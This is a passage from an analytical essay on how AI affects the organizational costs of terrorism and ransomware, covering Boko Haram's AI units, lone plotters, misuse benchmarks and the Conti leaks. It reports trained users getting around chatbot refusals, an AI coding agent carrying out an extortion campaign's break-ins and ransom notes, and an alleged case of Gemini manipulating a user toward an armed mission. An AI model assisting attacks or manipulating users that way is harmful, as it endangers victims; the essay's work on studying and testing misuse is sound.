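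The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. If Ivins did it, he had no need to recruit anyone, raise money or find a safe place to work. The army had employed him for about two decades and gave him a laboratory, materials and colleagues for the lawful purpose of developing vaccines. The preparation was long and required staff, as argued in the reply, but the attacker did not have to organize or fund it. An assessor who looked only at Ivins's own resources would have missed the danger.

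The scientific case against Ivins is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators used genetic tests to link the spores in the letters to a flask he kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the tests were consistent with this link but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including Ivins's late nights in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, but no court examined it. If someone else sent the letters, nobody knows what support that person had, and we can learn little from the case about organizational costs.

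The letters and Aum's attacks do not settle the question about pandemics. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and neither does the toxin Aum tried to make, so each release could harm only the people it reached. With a contagious disease, the first release could be enough to start a pandemic.

On the FBI's account, AI would have had little to offer Ivins, who was already an expert with a laboratory. It could matter more to someone who has lawful access to a laboratory but lacks expertise, such as a junior technician. That person's employer would cover the same costs that researchers cover for participants in an uplift trial, so a trial that provides everything except knowledge would match that situation quite closely.

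## Boko Haram's AI units and lone plotters

Al-Qaeda in Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo did most of their killing long before today's chatbots existed, so we can only guess what AI would have done for them. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, has used chatbots for several years, and some former members have described how. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

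In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published one of the first field studies of how an active terrorist organization uses AI. The study covers Boko Haram's two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026),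 Juelich attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the conflict.

The 27 former members are not a random sample because they were people who trusted a researcher enough to talk, though there was probably no other practical way to find them. Their accounts are better evidence that the factions organized their use of AI than of how many attacks it influenced. Specialists who worked with the tools may also overrate them. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

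According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, most of the accounts concern 2023 and 2024, and only one person could describe AI use as late as 2025. The models in these accounts are therefore well behind current ones in both capabilities and refusals.

### How the factions organized their use of AI

Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP to use AI around 2023, partly in person and partly online. They also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. At one session, trainers demonstrated the chatbots on a big screen to between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander described a workshop like this and said he first saw OpenAI's logo there. Former JAS members said they had also received training, through other jihadist contacts.

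Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people. According to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, leaders staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units questioned several companies' chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

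Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says leaders restricted access to keep oversight.

The questions were about captured weapons, explosives, tactics, vehicles, supplies and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. Former members said that chatbots refused some requests, but that trained users often got around the refusals.

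The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's results and, according to HSToday, does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A passage quoted by ASIS International seems to go further, describing gains in recruitment, intelligence gathering, procurement and communication that together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks, which no single gain would have allowed. Small gains, including reductions in organizational costs, could well add up in this way, but without measurements this remains a hypothesis.

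Researchers might be able to test part of it, because trainers reached different commanders at different times. With the dates, researchers could compare attacks under trained and untrained commanders, before and after the training. RAND used the timing of cash transfers in a similar way to study al-Qaeda in Iraq. But leaders chose whom to train and may have picked commanders who were already improving.

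### What AI saved and what it cost

In former members' accounts, chatbots helped Boko Haram most clearly by making expert advice easier to get. The group already had internet access, foreign advisers and experienced commanders. Juelich told the news agency AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. A unit in a remote camp could get an answer about an unfamiliar weapon without finding someone who had used one.

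AI may also have reduced the number of fighters an attack needed. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60 of them. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. In the campaign model, this is a tenfold fall in *k*, the number of people each attack needs.

The effect on losses could matter as much. Suppose a group recruits 60 fighters a month and does not want its force to shrink. If it loses 60 fighters in each attack, it can launch one a month. If it sends only 20 per attack, it can launch at least three a month, even if none return.

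One man's recollection is weak evidence for that conclusion. He did not say that 20 fighters could achieve what 200 had, and the smaller groups may have attacked easier targets. Guerrillas also used small units long before AI, so the commanders might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 men.

A second story suggests that much work remained after a chatbot had answered. Nigerian soldiers had dug trenches around their bases, and ISWAP's motorcyclists were dying in them. A commander had seen a motorcycle jump a bridge in a film, so the group asked AI how to do it. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* recounts that mechanics then modified the motorcycles while the riders dug practice trenches and rehearsed. They later took a base, but eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.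 If those were all the riders who tried, more than two thirds died.

Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But in the motorcyclists' case, lethal trial and error followed the AI advice, so only a group with fighters to spare could have used that advice.

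Money was probably the smallest of the new burdens. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so 20 of them would cost $400 a month, roughly what al-Qaeda in Iraq paid ten unmarried members in the mid-2000s. The Islamic State supplied many of the subscriptions. Staffing was a larger burden, because a bomb-maker who spends the day answering other people's questions has less time to make bombs. The arrangement makes sense only if each specialist can help many fighters.

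| Cost | What AI may have eased | What using AI required |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Finding someone who knows an unfamiliar weapon or vehicle | Trusted specialists to ask questions and interpret answers |
| Fighters | The number sent and lost in some attacks | Time and lives spent on practice |
| Training | Explaining a task step by step | Workshops, foreign trainers and places to meet |
| Logistics | Solving repair and supply problems | Laptops, internet access, accounts and payments |
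| Internal control | Reviewing failed attacks | Rules on who could use the tools |

Restricting access also meant that fighters had to send questions up the chain and wait for answers, which must sometimes have arrived too late to be useful. This is a version of Shapiro's trade-off between security and efficiency. If leaders let every fighter use a chatbot, they would get faster answers, but there would be more devices for an enemy to capture and more members acting on advice that no specialist had checked.

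HSToday argues that the units make AI know-how more durable because it no longer depends on any single member. This is true if one person dies or deserts, but a raid on a unit could remove a faction's best AI users and laptops that record the group's plans.

By these accounts, AI mostly made attacks easier, while adding a little to the work of running the organization. The interviewees did not describe the factions using AI to pay or feed fighters or to hold territory. The factions benefited from AI because they already had camps, an income and foreign allies.

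### What a safe haven contributes

Foreign trainers could teach dozens of commanders at once only because the commanders had somewhere to meet. The motorcyclists needed open ground where they could dig trenches and crash repeatedly without soldiers arriving.

Research suggests that a group operating where the police cannot go is protected from one of the two most common ways terrorist groups end. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Among those that had ended without splintering, 43 percent had entered politics, police and intelligence agencies had broken up 40 percent, and military force had ended only 7 percent. In the earlier model, protection from the police lowers *d*, the monthly chance that someone breaks up the group.

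However, a collapsed state does not necessarily offer this protection, and a small group of foreigners may be better off in a state that barely functions. *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), by Clinton Watts, Jacob Shapiro and Vahid Brown, used captured documents to study al-Qaeda's efforts in Somalia in the 1990s. The group's operatives ran into suspicious clans, extortion, bad roads and high costs. They found Kenya easier because its infrastructure worked, its police were weak, and its sovereignty discouraged foreign forces from intervening.

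David Carter found in *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012) that resources from state sponsors helped groups survive, but that groups whose sponsors gave them a safe haven were more likely to be destroyed by the state they attacked. His explanation is that a host may betray the group to avoid an attack on its own territory. Boko Haram has less to fear from such betrayal because its camps depend more on the weakness of the surrounding states than on a government's consent.

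Africa accounted for 86 percent of Islamic State activity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 49 percent in 2024, according to *Jihadist groups pose growing and expanding threat* by ACLED, a conflict-tracking organization. This fits the idea that such groups do best where governments are weak, although the share would also rise if the Islamic State became less active elsewhere. Either way, the trainers who visited Nigeria have other affiliates they could visit, and Juelich considers it likely that similar training has already reached some of them.

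Kempkey and colleagues point out that indiscriminate mass killing can alienate the communities a group relies on for recruits, resources and legitimacy. Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost Anbar partly for this kind of reason. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Local ties may be part of the reason, along with technical difficulty. If so, a haven among civilians lets a group fight for years but also gives it a reason to avoid the most destructive attacks.

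### Plotters without an organization

A lone plotter has almost no organizational costs and needs only to stay unnoticed until the attack. AI could therefore add proportionally more to a lone plotter's capabilities than to Boko Haram's.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. The plotters used the tools to learn faster, do research, visualize scenarios and get interactive guidance.

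Neither finding shows that AI caused more violence. Suppose that 100 people a year plan attacks and that the share who use chatbots rises from 5 percent to 40 percent, in line with chatbot use in the general population. AI-linked plots would rise eightfold even if chatbots didn't help the plotters at all. Similarly, some or all of the attackers responsible for the 70 deaths might have killed as many people without AI.

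Individual cases can be more informative, though they don't all support the same conclusion. On January 1, 2025, a serving US special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related matters. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him warnings and information already available on the internet. With his training and a search engine, he might well have managed without it.

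In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself. According to US investigators, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man, Daniel Park, of shipping him large amounts of explosive material and spending about two weeks at his home before the attack. Park died in custody before a trial. If the accusation was right, Bartkus also had a human accomplice, who supplied material that a chatbot could not.

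In other cases AI seems almost incidental. The German broadcaster DW reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. The images may reflect his state of mind, but starting a fire would not have required them.

DW notes that it is often hard to know how a plotter used AI, because security agencies do not release the information. Chat logs are appearing more often in court filings, which should help. To judge whether AI made a difference, an investigator would need to find an obstacle that had stopped the plotter, an AI answer that removed it, and reason to think the plotter could not easily have found that answer elsewhere.

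Sceptics doubt that many cases would pass this test. The article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves operational capability. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, similarly argues that amateurs often fail because of stress, poor tradecraft, lack of money or having nobody they can trust.

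These doubts are reasonable for the cases so far, but they could become outdated quickly. Most of the evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and even a small improvement in the average plotter's chances could lead to many more deaths if it applied to enough people. Lone plotters may also be easier to stop than groups. In biosecurity work quoted by ADF Magazine, Steph Guerra of RAND says that cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group or a state is harder to stop. On that view, a chatbot's refusal should do more to prevent attacks by isolated people than by groups like Boko Haram, which have their own specialists.

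Some extremists fall between Boko Haram's AI units and lone plotters. Researchers at Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats (not the Chinese AI company), told DW that extremists were sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Such extremists have begun to pool resources without recruiting anyone or renting a safe house.

### Can a chatbot replace a handler?

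Some attackers who seem to act alone have a handler, someone in an organization who guides them from a distance. In 2016, for instance, Islamic State operatives used messaging apps to coach attackers in Europe. A good handler gives practical advice, keeps the attacker committed and makes sure the attack suits the organization's aims. Some handlers also arrange money or weapons.

Chatbots can already do the first of these jobs to some extent. If they can do it reliably, an organization could direct more attackers with the same number of handlers, or people could get similar guidance without belonging to any organization.

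Using a chatbot avoids the risk that a human mentor is an informant, but this advantage is smaller if the chatbot runs on a company's servers, because the company could report the user to the police. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting whose perpetrator had allegedly planned it with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the police beforehand, but the company chose not to. A person who runs a downloaded model avoids this risk but needs suitable equipment and the knowledge to use it.

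Ingram argues that a chatbot might also supply the motive. His example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. In a lawsuit filed in March 2026, his father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, in love with him and held captive. He also alleges that Gemini sent Gavalas, armed, to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck and stage a catastrophic accident. No truck came, and nobody was attacked. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

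No court has ruled on these claims, and a single disputed case cannot establish that chatbots create attackers. If the allegations are true, however, the chatbot affected whether he tried at all, rather than making a willing attacker more capable, and uplift trials cannot detect that effect. It would also differ from the effect Juelich found in Nigeria, where the members had joined a violent movement before they used AI.

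A chatbot is less useful as a handler when the attacker lacks materials or nerve. It cannot deliver a weapon, and it has no cause of its own to serve. Keeping an attack in line with the cause may matter more to organizations than to attackers, because a group can lose the support it depends on if an attacker hits the wrong target.

### What prompt-based tests measure

Tech Against Terrorism launched a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI in July 2026. The organization's CTC Sentinel article, *Guardrails Under Test*, defines uplift as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. The definition includes gains in speed or reliability but excludes confident nonsense.

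The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models. They based their prompts on real terrorist cases and sent each one as a single request, with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave usable uplift. Ingram reports that models refused outright 57 percent of the time and, in another 15 percent of cases, expressed reluctance but supplied the material anyway. Refusal rates varied a good deal by subject and were highest for explosives, at around 80 percent.

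This is useful evidence about what models will output, which capability tests often ignore. As CTC Sentinel points out, a model's capability sets the upper limit on its uplift, but its guardrails and disposition determine how much it provides. The pilot was small for its subject, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the organization had listed, and only in English. If the testers spread the prompts evenly, each model answered about 92, or between three and four for each kind of misuse.

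The one-third figure is a share of responses to chosen prompts. It does not mean that AI helps a third of plotters or makes attacks a third more likely. Nobody tried to act on the answers, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio.

On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on its own exercise. According to Juelich, GAO investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid.

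The result is worrying, partly because these chatbots are among the most widely used in the world, but it mainly concerns the start of an attack. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of plans but still had to carry them out. Likewise, a person with a viable plan for bombing a city still has to obtain the explosives, avoid the police and go through with it.

In March 2026 August Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked the GAO for a broader review of how extremists use new technology. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) lists propaganda, misinformation and faster radicalization among his concerns. These concerns have more to do with recruitment, and so with organizational costs, than attack plans do.

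Neither the benchmark nor the GAO exercise, as Juelich describes it, tested an organized user who returns for months. Boko Haram's units had specialists who could recognize a poor answer, ask a better question, try the advice in a camp and come back with the result. This could make a large difference. If each request had an independent one-in-three chance of producing a useful answer, five requests would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once may well refuse again, but trained users also learn what works.

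Persistence can also help defenders, because a group that asks about weapons every week gives a developer many more chances to notice it than someone who asks once. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement, and Anthropic said it has dedicated threat intelligence teams. A test that sends one prompt and grades the reply leaves out both these defences and the attacker's persistence, so it may understate or overstate the risk of a real organization misusing the model.

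The benchmark that Digital Public Square is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation should fill part of the gap. It will simulate conversations with someone at risk of radicalizing to violence, so it can test how a chatbot behaves over several exchanges. The benchmark is better suited to lone plotters, and perhaps to cases like the one Gavalas's father alleges, than to a unit of 20 people.

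Developers and governments have so far paid more attention to other dangers than to conventional terrorism. Breaking Defense (2026) finds that AI companies have hired staff and awarded grants to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but have done relatively little about conventional attacks. Terrorbombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Tech Against Terrorism says that governments' pre-release reviews focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. Boko Haram's known uses of AI are all conventional, so a model could have given the group every benefit its former members described without reaching the biological and chemical thresholds discussed earlier.

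Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods and keep coming back. A realistic test might give a red team several months, a few weapons specialists and practical problems taken from past insurgencies. The testers could record how many problems the team solved with and without AI, how many hours of specialist time it used, and how soon the developer noticed. The specialist hours would give a rough estimate of how many people a group using AI could do without.

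Designing such a test requires knowing how real groups work, and that information is scattered. A company looking only at its own logs might see a series of questions about motorcycles without knowing that a commander was planning to storm a base. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers may learn things from interviews that the other two don't know. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information.

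## Ransomware: the Conti company and the lone extortionist

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, so the victim must restore them from backups or pay the attackers for the key. Many attackers also steal the files and threaten to publish them. Because these groups attack for money, researchers can sometimes compare what a group earns with what it spends to keep operating.

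Ransomware groups usually split the work. Operators write the software, maintain the servers and run the website where stolen files appear. Affiliates use the software to attack victims and share the ransom with the operators. Access brokers break into networks and sell the access. Affiliates don't have to write software, but Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) point out in *Conti Inc* that affiliates still need good technical knowledge.

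Conti, which appeared in 2020, was one of the most prolific ransomware operators. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, it declared its full support for the Russian government. Two days later, an anonymous Twitter account, allegedly belonging to a Ukrainian security researcher, began publishing the group's internal chats. The main set contains about 168,000 messages and starts in June 2020, with a gap of more than ten weeks the following winter.

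### Eighty-one people on one payroll list

In one message, a manager called Mango sent Conti's leader, Stern, a list of teams and their monthly pay. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the list, and the averages in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Team | People | Pay per month | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
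| Reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

The security company Secureworks also counted 81 people, with average pay of about $1,800, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*. The two analyses probably agree because they used the same list. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site that published a series on the leak, found that Mango counted 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 on July 30. Gray and colleagues think Mango's list covers only part of Conti. The chats contain 463 usernames, but these include affiliates, and some people used more than one name. So Mango's part of the business had between 60 and 90 salaried staff in mid-2021,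 and nobody has a firm figure for Conti as a whole.

Conti's average wage was more than three times the $540 a month that Packet Storm gives for an average Russian household, but it was still low for a skilled programmer. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month on criminal forums, commenters accused it of recruiting "galley slaves".

Conti also hired through ordinary job sites. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022), the group's human resources staff bought unauthorized access to the CV database of a Russian recruitment site. They removed names from CVs before passing them on, so that managers would not learn whom they were hiring. Coders could earn a bonus by recommending someone who stayed more than a month. In another article in its series, Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the department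 spent thousands of dollars a month on job site subscriptions.

Some recruits didn't know they were joining a criminal group. Managers told applicants that the company made software for security testers. One programmer thought he was working on an advertising system, when he was probably building part of Trickbot, the malware Conti used to get into victims' computers. Stern explained that a coder might see only one module of a project, and that Conti offered a raise to those who worked out what the project was for. This eased the shortage of trusted people that had held back Aum Shinrikyo, because Conti could use a programmer's skills for months before it had to tell him the truth.

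Keeping people was harder. Krebs on Security describes repetitive work, days without a break and managers who ignored requests for time off. Testers had to check the group's software against Microsoft's antivirus updates about every four hours. Conti sometimes dismissed many employees at once after a security breach and then had to replace them. In May 2021 Stern wanted to hire 100 more people. Conti also fined staff for poor work and used the fines to fund an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary.

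Conti had several physical offices, including two for the people who spoke to victims. A manager called Target looked after their budgets, equipment and staff. Ordinary purchases also cost the group more because it was criminal. It seems to have spent $60,000 on a commercial security-testing program, half for the licence and half to pay a legitimate company that secretly bought the licence on Conti's behalf.

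### Small bills and many meetings

Conti struggled to pay for its servers on time. Several times a week, staff asked managers for money to cover overdue invoices. In March 2021, the fund for servers, software and subscriptions was $1,240 short. In September 2020, an employee called Carter told Stern that somebody had forgotten to renew an internet domain and that the group had probably lost control of infected computers as a result. Each of those computers could have led to a ransom. An AI agent with no hacking ability might have earned Conti a good deal of money by paying the bills on time.

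Ruellan and colleagues tried to measure how much of the work was of this kind. They took the 137 people who had written enough to analyse and used software to sort their vocabulary into five topics: business, technical matters, internal management, malware, and customer service. They found that only 4 percent, about five people, kept mainly to one topic. They call the rest all-rounders and conclude that a large ransomware operation needs many skills besides technical ones.

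The label is a little misleading, because the method measures what people talked about rather than what they did. A tester who complained about pay and asked for a new password would look like an all-rounder. The US Department of Justice describes one member, Maksim Galochkin, as a specialist who altered the ransomware to get it past antivirus programs and managed others who did the same. The two descriptions can both be right, because Conti had specialists who spent much of their time coordinating with one another.

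### How much did Conti earn?

Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in confirmed or likely ransom payments to Conti, and $31.2 million in expenses, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. They consider their income figure incomplete and cite an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis company, of $180 million for 2021 alone. The US Department of Justice gave an FBI estimate of at least $150 million by January 2022. Ruellan and colleagues repeat a figure of $2.7 billion for 2021, which is hard to believe because Chainalysis put payments to all ransomware groups that year at a little over $600 million.

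Affiliates took a large part of what victims paid. At 17 of the 32 known Conti payment addresses, the money was immediately split between two wallets. Conti's share ranged from 5 to 40 percent and was most often 20 percent. If Conti had kept only 20 percent of the $77.9 million, it would have had $15.6 million, half of its identified expenses. It may have kept more, because some payments showed no split. But Gray and colleagues found $57.4 million of the total by searching for split payments. If Conti kept 20 percent of those and all of the other $20.5 million, it would have had about $32 million, barely enough to cover its expenses. So on the traced payments alone, Conti may have made little or no profit, even though victims paid more than twice what it spent.

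Conti could still afford its ordinary staff. The wages on Mango's list come to about $1.8 million a year. If Conti received 20 percent of the $180 million that Chainalysis estimated for 2021, or $36 million, those wages would have taken about 5 percent of its share. In the campaign model's terms, Conti was probably shorter of suitable people (*L*) than of money for wages. AI could have helped by doing work that Conti struggled to find people for, even though it would have saved little in wages.

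### Protection without a contract

Most cybercrime groups are small and loosely organized. Groups with a safe haven sometimes come to resemble companies, according to research cited by Ruellan and colleagues and based on interviews with more than 200 people linked to cybercrime.

Conti's members mostly worked Moscow hours and wrote in Russian. The Intercept (2022) found no sign in the chats of formal ties to the Russian government, though Russian intelligence seems to have approached members at least once. Some members believed Stern had protection. Fokker and Tologonov (2022) quote one who said Stern was close to the FSB, Russia's security service, and that without him they would have ended up like REvil, a rival group whose members Russia had arrested. This is hearsay, but it suggests that staff thought their safety depended on one man's connections.

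Later events fit the idea of selective protection. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes a managed market in which protection depends on a criminal's political value. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Russian authorities took no action against people linked to Conti and Trickbot but shut down services that criminals used to turn stolen funds into cash.

The protection does not extend beyond Russia. Georgian authorities caught Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow who had worked with extortionists linked to Conti, and a US court sentenced him to 102 months in prison (Apostol, 2026, *Conti, Akira Affiliate Sentenced to 102 Months in Prison*). It is also not always clear who can offer protection. According to The Record's *Moscow man accused of posing as FSB officer to extort Conti ransomware*, a man allegedly contacted Conti in September 2022, pretended to be an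 FSB officer and demanded a large payment to spare its members from prosecution. The scheme could only have worked on people who thought the FSB might prosecute them and might take a bribe not to.

Protection may also have cost Conti its secrets, since it was the statement of support for Russia that apparently provoked the leak.

### One person and a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who seemed to need almost none of Conti's organization. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do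 what might once have required a team.

The agent looked for weakly protected networks, helped break into them, wrote and disguised software, and collected and sorted the stolen data. It then studied the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more.

| Job | At Conti | In the 2025 case |
|---|---|---|
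| Breaking into networks | Affiliates and salaried hackers | The agent, under one person's direction |
| Writing and disguising software | Coders, testers and other specialists | Mostly the agent |
| Deciding how much to demand | Researchers and negotiators | The agent made recommendations |
| Persuading victims to pay | Negotiators and a well-known website | The agent wrote the notes, but had no reputation to draw on |
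| Hiring, pay and office management | Human resources staff and managers | Not needed |
| Collecting and laundering money | Managers and outside services | Still necessary |
| Avoiding arrest | A tolerant government and false names | Still necessary |

AI does not fully explain why the extortionist could work without a staff like Conti's. The extortionist stole data but did not encrypt it, and so did not have to maintain encryption software or help paying victims recover their files. A criminal without AI could have made the same choice.

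A lone extortionist has more trouble being believed than a group like Conti. A few samples can prove that an attacker has the files, but the victim must also believe that paying will keep them private. A ransomware group can show that its key works by unlocking one file, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a stolen document. Conti had a name and a record, and a reason to keep its promises if it wanted the next victim to pay. A stranger who appears for a month and then changes names has no such record or incentive, and AI can't supply the record even if it makes the threat sound more convincing.

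Anthropic reported what the extortionist demanded, but not how much anyone paid. It could see what the agent did, but might not have known about a partner who laundered money or answered victims' messages elsewhere. So although the case is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the labour of a break-in, it is weak evidence that one person can make a living this way.

### Mules, banks and bitcoin

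Research from before ransomware became a large business suggests that criminals can have plenty to steal and still earn little. In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that the supply of stolen passwords did not limit theft from American bank accounts. A bank can reverse a transfer that a thief makes with someone else's password, so the thief needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and passes the money on in a way the bank cannot undo. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss, and the thief has to find another mule.

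If a gang can reach accounts containing *V* dollars a month, and has *M* mules who can each move *m* dollars, its monthly takings are at most

$$\min(V,\ M \times m)$$

Suppose a gang has passwords to accounts worth $1 million, and ten mules who can each move $5,000 before a bank notices. The gang can take only $50,000, even if AI helps it steal ten times as many passwords. Florêncio and Herley argued mainly from banking rules and the logic of the business. They did not count mules, so their paper explains how a shortage of mules could arise but does not establish how severe it was.

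*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, measures a different trade, the sale of medicines, imitation luxury goods and software through spam. Over three months they followed the links in a huge collection of spam to the sellers' websites. They recorded who registered and hosted the sites, and placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks processed the card payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller who lost a web address could buy another cheaply, but replacing a bank took time and money.

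This suggests that sending more spam would be of little use if the banks closed the accounts. It doesn't prove that banks were limiting sales at the time, because the sellers may have used those three banks for convenience and sold as much as customers wanted.

Cryptocurrency eased both bottlenecks for extortionists. Victims send the bitcoin themselves and can't reverse the payment, so the attacker needs neither a mule to receive it nor a bank willing to process cards. The attacker still has to exchange the bitcoin for money that is safe to spend.

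Gray and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Click Trajectories*, looked for similar bottlenecks in Conti's finances. They found that more than 90 percent of identified ransom money came from either the American exchange Gemini or an unidentified group of addresses, which may belong to a trading desk used by firms that negotiate for victims. They suggest that governments could intervene at these two sources. But their method partly produced this result, because they searched for likely payments by looking for addresses that had received almost all their money from reputable exchanges or from that same unidentified group. Among the payments they already knew about, the two sources account for about 71 percent. Blocking them might also only make victims buy bitcoin elsewhere, since they are where victims got the money, not where Conti spent it.

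Conti's members seem to have had little trouble cashing out. Wallets in the leak sent $4.3 million to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, exchanges that check customers' identities. If laundering had been difficult, employees would presumably have been more careful, or fewer of them would have got away with it. Payments were therefore probably not what limited Conti in 2020 and 2021, though they may matter more now that Russia has closed some of the services criminals used. A lone extortionist also has to launder all the money personally, whereas Conti divided the job among its managers, affiliates and staff.

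### What a crew without a payroll could do

The payment studies suggest that cheaper attacks would not necessarily raise criminals' income by much. But AI could still make attacks more common, because a crew with almost no payroll needs much less income to keep operating.

Conti needed $146,294 a month to pay the people on Mango's list. If it kept 20 percent of each ransom, its victims had to pay about $731,000 a month to cover those wages. Three people who used AI for the rest of the work, paid themselves Conti's average wage and had no affiliates would need about $5,400 a month, leaving other expenses aside. A single payment of $75,000, the lowest demand in the 2025 case, would support them for almost 14 months.

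That could change who gets attacked. Check Point Research describes Conti's victims as large companies with millions of dollars in revenue. A three-person crew could make a living from clinics, schools and small firms that would not have been worth Conti's time, and it could survive several months without a payment.

An operator might save far more by replacing affiliates with AI than by dismissing a few testers. When Conti kept 20 percent of a ransom, the affiliate received the other 80 percent, partly for breaking in. An operator whose AI could do the affiliate's work might keep most of that share, but probably not all of it, because affiliates also bring their own access to victims and take some of the risk.

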